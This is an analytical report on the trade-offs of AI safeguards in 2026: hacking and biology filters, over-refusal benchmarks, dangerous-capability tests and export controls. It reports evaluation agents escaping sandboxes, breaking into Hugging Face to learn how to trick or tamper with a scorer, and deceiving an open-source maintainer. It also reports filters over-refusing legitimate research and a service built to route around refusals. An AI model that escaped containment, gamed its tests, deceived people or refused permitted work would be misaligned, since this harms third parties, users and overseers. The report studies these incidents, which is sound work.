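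Two of the letter's arguments are hard to reconcile. The signatories say that other models can do what alarmed the government, but if so, defenders could switch to those models too. The arguments are compatible only if Fable was better at other defensive work, such as writing secure code. The suspension barely affected the security requests that Fable's filter blocked, because the filter was already passing them to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Organisations using Mythos 5 lost more, since no other available model was as good at writing exploits. Some regained access after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad.

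The letter and the interviews with its supporters date from the first few days, so their claims about security are predictions. Research on the actual effects is recent. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which draws on evidence from Project Glasswing, appeared in November.

The suspension made a good natural experiment because every Fable user lost the model on the same day. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tracks how often projects accepted code changes from Fable users before, during and after the suspension, and compares them with developers who never used Fable. The strongest model Fable users still had, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower than Fable on a standard coding test. The paper concludes overall that higher-scoring models did not get more work done. This makes it less likely that losing Fable severely hampered the developers who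 write and repair software, but accepted code is a poor measure of security, and the comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

The stricter classifier may have harmed defenders more than the suspension did. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but the classifier went into service on 1 July and Anthropic didn't announce a large cut in false positives until September. Moussouris had predicted this kind of harm. She argued that removing the behaviour Amazon found would inevitably make a model worse at repairing code, because defenders ask for a repair and a test of it every day.

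She had seen a similar problem before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among governments, added "intrusion software" to its list, but worded the entry so broadly that it also covered responding to incidents and reporting security flaws. She was part of the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that some researchers fear AI companies will remove useful defensive abilities to avoid similar treatment. Anthropic has since moved the other way in one respect, by opening a larger scheme in October with three levels of access for vetted security professionals and moving Glasswing's members into it.

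### More flaws than people can repair

Access to a model is of limited use to a defender who can't repair what it finds. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and published its progress up to 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
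| Confirmed as real and this serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to get reports directly. Only 14% had a patch. Anthropic expected many more patches, since most reports were recent, and thought it had missed some unannounced ones. But it called the low number a "genuine problem". Several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

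By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer repairing ten such flaws one at a time would need 20 weeks, and four would still be open after 90 days. Giving more people a model that finds flaws adds to this backlog unless the model also helps with the repairs. Companies that own their code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

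All of these flaws were in the software before anyone reported them, and attackers with a similar model would eventually have found many of them. The added danger is that more people learn about a flaw before every user is safe from it.

A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. Anyone who has not installed the update is then an easier target. People who find flaws usually withhold the details for about 45 days after a patch appears, but the patch itself is public. A model that writes exploits quickly shortens the time between the patch and the first attack, so users have to install updates sooner.

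### The outages of November 2026

Installing updates in a hurry carries its own risk, because a poorly tested patch can break the system it was meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), linked these outages to AI only indirectly, through the rush to patch flaws that AI has found.

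The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any connection between the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching, but no other outage has been officially linked to it, so it would be a mistake to blame the grounded flights on AI safety measures.

Restricted release also probably didn't cause the hurry. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to everyone in April, software makers would have had to repair the same flaws while attackers were already using the model. The head start probably gave software makers more time to test their patches, although a longer one would have been better.

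### Withholding weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, agreed with that assessment and confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

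Secrecy harms defenders less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because maintainers need the details to fix such a flaw. The remedy for a weak encryption algorithm is to replace it, which organisations can start doing without knowing how the attack works. The newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are already available as a replacement, and the new weaknesses do not affect them.

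While the methods stay secret, defenders can't tell which of their systems to convert first, and outside researchers can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat. The secret may not last, since two companies found such weaknesses in encryption independently and a third could do the same. Anyone who records encrypted traffic now may be able to read it once the methods get out.

The switch to the new standards could be slow. Many servers kept offering export-grade encryption long after the US government relaxed the rules that had led to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027.

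## Do bioweapon filters hold back work against disease?

Anthropic made its filter against biological misuse even broader than its filter against hacking. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the filter blocked almost every question about biology. Scientists who want to use the company's best models for research on viruses or drugs now have to apply for access. Other developers' models also refuse to help with some routine research. But nobody seems to have measured whether a filter has delayed a vaccine, a treatment or the response to an outbreak.

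### Why vaccine research resembles weapons research

Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Drug research can also involve poisons. The blood pressure medicine captopril exists because scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why biology is hard to filter. A request for help with growing a virus or purifying a toxin looks much the same whether the user wants to make a medicine or a weapon.

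The same goes for research on how viruses evolve. Health agencies that know which mutations help bird flu spread among mammals can watch for them in farm animals.

Asking users what they intend would not reliably identify weapons work, because scientists don't always know what their work is for. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

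### Fable 5's biology filter

As with hacking, Anthropic accepted many false positives because a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It was cautious because Fable 5 outperforms experts on some very complex biological tasks and, by the company's assessment, could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If that assessment is right, the marginal risk was larger than in the hacking case that led to the June suspension, where weaker models could do the same things.

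On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier, after rewriting its rules in more detail with advice from internal and outside experts. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the fallback model. Users can now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors get more help with clinical questions.

The update did little for researchers. The filter still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% cut in blocked requests covers everyone who asks about biology, and most of them are presumably not scientists. If researchers had sent 10 of every 100 blocked requests, the filter could have kept blocking all 10 and still cut the total by 85%.

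These researchers still had Opus 5, so they lost only the extra help that the stronger model would have given. That loss is hard to estimate but probably matters. At the June launch, Anthropic said that the new models were already proposing novel hypotheses in the life sciences. In August it reported that Claude had designed protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be a first step towards a drug. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that the company used both Mythos and Opus models for this work. At the time, its most capable model still blocked such tasks for outside scientists. The same article notes that many aspects of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability. A better model in the early stages would therefore bring the finished drug forward by less than one might expect.

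Since August, the main change for professionals has been a separate route to access that requires vetting. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the company and the US government had set up a programme for access to Mythos 5.1's biology abilities, but scientists could not yet enrol. Life scientists can now apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Most outside biologists therefore could not use the strongest Claude models for research for at least twelve weeks, from 9 June to 1 September.

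### How often do models refuse harmless work?

The answer depends heavily on what testers count as harmless. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models from ten developers 542 questions, repeating each question ten times. The researchers work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and 15 specialists with doctorates wrote the questions. They classed 144 questions as safe to answer for anyone, because these cover harmless biology or touch on dangerous subjects only in general terms. They thought models should refuse the other 398 when ordinary users ask them.

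SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the refusal of legitimate science as a problem for only a minority of models. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, and the main exceptions were Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the smallest share of harmless questions, 76.3%, and refused the largest share of dangerous ones, 96.4%. At the other extreme, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the dangerous questions. The harmless questions that the strictest Claude models refused were mostly close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or the history of bioweapons, so most students would rarely notice the filter.

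A developer can make a model refuse many more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones, at least up to a point. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions in May and 73.5% in July, while the share of harmless questions it answered barely changed. Beam's developers tested their model on the same questions in November, and it refused 64.6% of the dangerous ones and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Going further seems to be harder, since the models that refused more than 90% of the dangerous questions also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones.

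These results describe the public's experience better than a virologist's. Of the 398 questions in the dangerous group, 149 are about dual-use research, and Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists have the answers. Some of the 149 are detailed questions about standard methods, such as measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. A model gets full marks for refusing all of these, even though a vaccine developer might need to ask them every week.

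*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on work closer to what researchers do every day. The agents got 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom developers do. One hazardous task was to plan the production of an unnamed protein, and only the attached data file revealed that it was toxic. The team tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent, and ran every task three times.

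The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds.

A filter that blocked tasks at random would refuse routine and hazardous tasks equally often, so most of these systems did worse than chance. Suppose one task in ten conceals a hazard and a filter has the highest refusal rate in each range. Out of 100 tasks, it would refuse about 67 of the 90 routine ones and 6 of the 10 hazardous ones. Hazards would make up about 8.5% of the refused tasks but 14% of those that got through. The filter would still stop some hazards, but the tasks it refused would be less likely than average to conceal one.

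Vocabulary seems to explain this. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model examined the data. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%.

In BioTIER, where the question itself usually reveals the danger, the strictest models refused about 95% of the dangerous questions and 10% to 25% of the harmless ones, so the earlier result does not mean that filters generally stop fewer weapons requests than harmless ones. Together, the two tests suggest that filters are fairly good at stopping a beginner who asks openly but poor at stopping an expert who hides the hazard in a data file. They also suggest that an honest expert, who has no reason to avoid the usual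 technical terms, may be refused more often than a dishonest one.

Models that examine the data before deciding whether to refuse a task might do better, but the gain so far is small. When the researchers asked models to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%. The filters had blocked so many tasks that few were left for the models to judge.

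Wintermute and colleagues mostly work at two biotech companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, so they have an interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, complaining about using AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". But they accept that a cautious developer could reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. They also did not test Fable 5, which would probably have blocked more of these tasks.

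A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it tells safe requests from dangerous ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, also used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

On the measure J, a perfect filter scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Most configurations in BioSecBench-Refusal would score below 0. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models sets of matching protein-design tasks in which only the target changed, from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins from tightly controlled pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest tasks, so its extra refusals fell on less risky work.

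Even this measure depends on a debatable definition of risk. The goal of some "risky" tasks is a molecule that binds to a toxin, and such a molecule could be the basis of an antidote.

Refusals do more damage in long automated tasks, because a single refusal can stop the whole job. If each of ten steps had a 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of jobs would not finish. Anthropic's fallback reduces this problem for Fable users, since a weaker model can continue the work.

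### The hantavirus and Lassa cases

In May 2026 hantavirus, a group of viruses that people usually catch from rodents, broke out on the cruise ship MV Hondius. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web's brief account does not give the number of people affected, the model they were using or the amount of time they lost.

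If this was the cruise ship outbreak, Fable 5's filter probably didn't cause the refusal, because Fable came out a month later. A refusal at the height of the outbreak must have come from an older Claude model with a narrower filter. The agency also had larger problems. Stobbe (2026), in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*, quoted the warning "we are not prepared".

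A vaccine researcher in Nigeria has described a similar experience with Lassa fever, a viral disease that kills people in West Africa every year. After a recent resurgence, Nigeria's government asked scientists to develop vaccines. The researcher wanted to choose fragments of the virus for a vaccine by comparing the genes of strains circulating in the country. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped with the design, and the researcher is now ready to begin laboratory work.

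The vaccine project therefore went ahead. Because of the filters, the researcher spent time changing models and may have got worse help from DeepSeek than the other two could have given, but has not estimated either effect. This is one person's account, and it doesn't include the wording of the requests or the versions of the models. But it fits the test results, since Lassa virus is on the US list of tightly controlled pathogens and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused very little in BioTIER.

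An attacker can switch to DeepSeek too. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and argues that strict filters on closed models offer little practical security if capable open models answer freely. The filters are most likely to hold back people who follow rules about which software they may use. A government agency such as the CDC, unlike a terrorist, may not be free to send an urgent question to a Chinese model.

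The harms and benefits also fall on different people. Everyone benefits if a filter prevents a pandemic, but if it slows a Lassa vaccine, it mostly harms people in West Africa.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training instead of filtering what the model may answer. Some AI models for biology learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. Some developers chose not to train their models on virus data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

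The best-known example is Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, and its partners released in 2025. They trained it on DNA from across the living world but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In tests, it predicted the effects of mutations in the proteins of human viruses about as well as guessing would. They intended this, but it also makes the model nearly useless for designing vaccines against those viruses. Developers can't make an exception for a trusted scientist, as they could with a filter, because the model never acquired the knowledge.

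Further training can restore some of the ability a model loses when its developers leave out viral data. Evo 2's weights and many viral genomes are public, so others can train the model on what its developers excluded. Black and colleagues did this in 2025 with 110 viruses that infect humans. The retrained model became somewhat better at predicting the sequences of viruses it had not seen, but the gains were limited. On one test involving the virus that causes COVID-19, it scored 0.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

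Leaving out the data therefore mainly affects people who lack the skill or computing power to put it back. That includes most amateurs, but also small laboratories that work on neglected diseases.

A third option is to control access to the data. In early 2026, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and colleagues proposed a framework that would base access to biological data on how dangerous the data are. Pannu told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access". Guerra, a researcher at the think tank RAND, supports a similar tiered system, combined with large projects to produce data for curing diseases, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

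This would suit vaccine developers better than removing the data from every model, if approval is quick and open to scientists in countries such as Nigeria. It would work best for unpublished data, because genomes that have been public for years are already on too many computers to withdraw.

### What earlier pathogen controls cost

Researchers have measured the effects of an older set of controls on dangerous biology, the US rules on "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. The United States tightened these rules after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Laboratories that hold select agents must register with the government, and their staff must pass security checks.

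Dias and colleagues (2010) studied scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws. They used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not on the list, as a comparison. The number of papers and researchers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, when the government was also spending far more on defence against bioterrorism. But the grant money spent per paper rose to roughly two to five times its earlier level. Scientists also entered and left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* group.

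The rules may not have caused the whole increase in cost. A sudden increase in funding can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because new laboratories take years to build and staff. Papers are also an imperfect measure of progress against disease.

AI filters probably hinder researchers much less than the select-agent rules did, because the rules affect everyone in the country who works with a listed pathogen, whereas a filter withholds one source of advice and users can often find another. But the study is a warning that researchers can be heavily burdened even while their field appears to thrive. A similar comparison of laboratories before and after June 2026 could show whether Fable's filter affected their work.

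### What the filters have stopped

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published such evidence about its own products before. The scientists had got around Anthropic's ban on access from their countries, and the company closed the accounts it identified. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

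| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | The filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The filter blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones. |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. |
| Cataloguing and redesigning animal venoms | The work went ahead largely unhindered. |
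| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | The work went ahead largely unhindered. |

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The headline overstates the filter's role, since the filter stopped the requests outright in only one case. In the others, Anthropic closed accounts.

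The bird flu case is the best evidence that a filter can limit dangerous help. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. BioTIER supports part of this account, since Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of its dangerous questions and Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, while the more capable Opus models refused over 90%. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models, and the researcher could also have used other companies' models.

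In the case of the mosquito-borne virus, the filter led Anthropic to a much larger operation. The request had come through a service that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, hidden access to Claude. Anthropic closed the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days and then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for the change because the operator had described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

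Anthropic allowed most of the work in the other three cases by design. It built the filter mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The users in these cases were trained scientists, and much of their work had a plausible medical purpose. The poxvirus project aimed to weaken a virus, and the venom project was looking for painkillers and antidepressants. A filter strict enough to stop such projects would also stop many people developing drugs. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that filters cannot reliably separate good from bad uses at this level, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology abilities is to vet the users.

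It is uncertain how much a novice would gain without a filter. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology laboratory work. But the AI group showed some signs of improvement on individual steps, and so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Today's models are also much more capable, and Anthropic says it can no longer rule out that they would help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

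None of the five cases involved Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The filter may have kept such researchers away from the stronger models, or they may have found the older ones good enough.

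## Can tests for dangerous capabilities cause harm themselves?

Developers work out how strict a model's filters need to be partly by testing the model without them. In 2026, several of these dangerous-capability evaluations affected real companies and people. The most serious case was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, where filters later hindered the responders. Better containment would probably have prevented most of the harm, but the tests also contributed, because testers told very capable models to hack and removed many of the usual restrictions.

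### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

If a model with its filters on fails to break into a practice system, evaluators can't tell whether it lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. They need to know which, because an attacker may get past the filter or steal the model. The case for restricting Anthropic's Mythos models, for instance, rests largely on capability tests run with their safeguards off.

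OpenAI gives much the same reason in its technical report on the July intrusion. The company was using ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its products. It also let some models reason for far longer than it allows for customers, to find the upper limit of the models' ability.

Evaluators also want tests to be realistic. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so testing a model on an isolated machine may understate what it could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, gave them access to the open internet partly for this reason, according to its *Incident Report*.

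A biology test usually produces text, which is harmless until somebody acts on it. In a hacking test, the model itself takes actions on computer systems, and the skills it uses to attack a practice target would also work against a real company. The main protection for outsiders is the sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep the model away from other systems.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

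OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Many copies worked at once as agents, each in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. On 8 July, some agents reached the public internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store material related to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems.

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI (2026) first said publicly that the agents wanted the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI shared with the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Some agents did want the solutions, but the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents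 showed some caution about damage. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agent had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages that their sandboxes should have prevented, and 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the actions in the attack failed, but the agents still ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets that its users download, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

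Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through AI-assisted monitoring, and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity in its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. It therefore took nine days from the first break-in, and four from Hugging Face's announcement, to identify the source.

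OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent in training reach the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, added protections and let hacking tests resume on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led it to respond sooner.

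The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved and that may have been impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent that can't solve a task honestly but has a huge budget for trying has more reason to look for a way to cheat.

### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Seven models had made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge, and in 10 of those attempts an agent had taken unapproved action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, though it says that in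 several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. This is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. Most of the activity traces back to one persistent agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

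Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 hacking tests and disclosed three incidents, according to a Chinese news report, Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). During tests with an outside partner, Claude models gained access to real servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies did not know about the incidents until Anthropic told them. Qianlong describes the incidents as escapes, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says that the models had internet access by accident and did not technically break out of anything.

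| Tests run by | Internet access | What the models did | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got past the block | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, code and internal data |
| AISI | Allowed on purpose | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people | AISI | None found |
| Anthropic and a partner | Left open by mistake | Entered real servers, uploaded a malicious package | Anthropic | Unauthorised access |

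Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs is a far lower rate than AISI's 10 in 122, but presumably few of Anthropic's runs had an open connection to the internet. The AISI figure is probably a better guide to how often incidents occur when a very capable model has a hard task, open internet access and no one watching in real time.

AISI responded the fastest of the three, ending every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI found it through general network monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the test. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

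AISI's test had faulty tasks too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so better tasks would have solved only part of the problem.

### What changed afterwards

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all work with the research prototype. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as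 the activity being monitored.

On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, Qianlong reports. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, because its safety case was based on the assumption that they could not reach the live internet, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

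The pause lasted until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. AISI is adding finer controls on which sites its agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

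These measures have drawbacks for safety as well as for speed. While ExploitGym was off, OpenAI could not use it to measure how dangerous its next models were. The company tried to limit this problem by moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, named the intrusion as an example of the danger. Yet the bill would require developers to report serious incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The intrusion began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the intrusion, and its writers may not have imagined such a case.

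### When the result of a test is the hazard

Hacking tests also produce dangerous information, but developers can often make it harmless by patching the software, which isn't possible with a new poison. For example, when OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in another company's software, OpenAI reported them and the company worked on patches.

The best-known example comes from drug discovery. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, described an exercise they had done for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. Their software normally proposed drug molecules and avoided toxic ones. To see how someone could misuse it, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including some known chemical weapons and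 many new compounds.

The researchers made none of these molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and anyone who wanted to use a new poison would still have to work out how to produce it. There is no sign that the exercise hurt anyone. But it created a new list of possible weapons, and the researchers acknowledged that deleting the list would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate it. Publishing the exercise alerted others in their field to a danger the researchers had not considered until the conference invited them, but it also showed anyone with bad intentions that the idea worked.

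Evaluators who test AI models for biological risk have a similar problem. A set of hard questions about weapons would help a terrorist if it included the correct answers, and a detailed list of the questions a model got right might help too. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the evaluators hold the dangerous material themselves. They can reduce the risk by keeping the questions private, publishing only overall scores and, where possible, testing skills on harmless organisms. The risk is still a prediction, as there seems to be no public case in which material from an AI biology test helped someone cause harm.

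### Would less testing be safer?

Defenders of these tests usually argue that an untested model would do more harm after its release. This is convincing for models that the public will use, because without tests a developer would have to guess which abilities its filters need to block, and would learn of its mistakes only when customers or criminals found them. AISI argues similarly about its own incident, saying that it exists to find such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use.

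The defence is weaker for the July intrusion, because the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released. OpenAI could still have learned from testing it what later models would be able to do. But the public did not need protection from the prototype, at least while it stayed inside the company.

Even without the hacking test, it might not have stayed there. Agents had reached the internet during ordinary training in May, and another did so in September. OpenAI has also described a model in internal use that tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments. A developer that gave up hacking tests would still need strong containment for everything else it does with its models, and would know less about how strong that containment had to be.

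Most of the harm at Hugging Face therefore looks like a failure of containment and monitoring. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. No outsider has confirmed this, because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded its safeguards from their investigation. But OpenAI had enough warning even from the monitors it had then, and it would probably have prevented the intrusion if it had stopped the tests on 27 June or kept them off after 5 July.

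The tests themselves added some danger because the models were told to hack, given unsolvable tasks and left running for a very long time. Evaluators can remove some of this danger without spoiling the measurement. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standard instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. Telling a model to stay within bounds need not make it worse at the assigned hacking, so testers could keep those instructions while switching off the classifiers.

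AISI's incident is the clearest case of a test's design causing harm, or nearly causing it. AISI had given its agents internet access to make the test realistic, so they did not need to escape. An offline copy of the web would have protected the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive, but it might also have hidden that the agent was willing to deceive him.

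## Have chip export controls led to smuggling and racing?

Chip controls make it harder to train a powerful AI model, whereas filters and tests apply to models that already exist. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Critics say that this has created a large black market, strengthened China's own chipmakers and made the race to build powerful AI more reckless. They are right about the black market, but China would probably have more computing power without the controls. The evidence on Chinese chipmaking is mixed, and the claim about racing rests mostly on theory.

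### What the controls are for

The main rules began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and, separately, of the machines that make them. It feared that China would use the computing power to modernise its military, including by designing nuclear weapons, and to carry out mass surveillance. Criminal misuse of AI models was not among its reasons.

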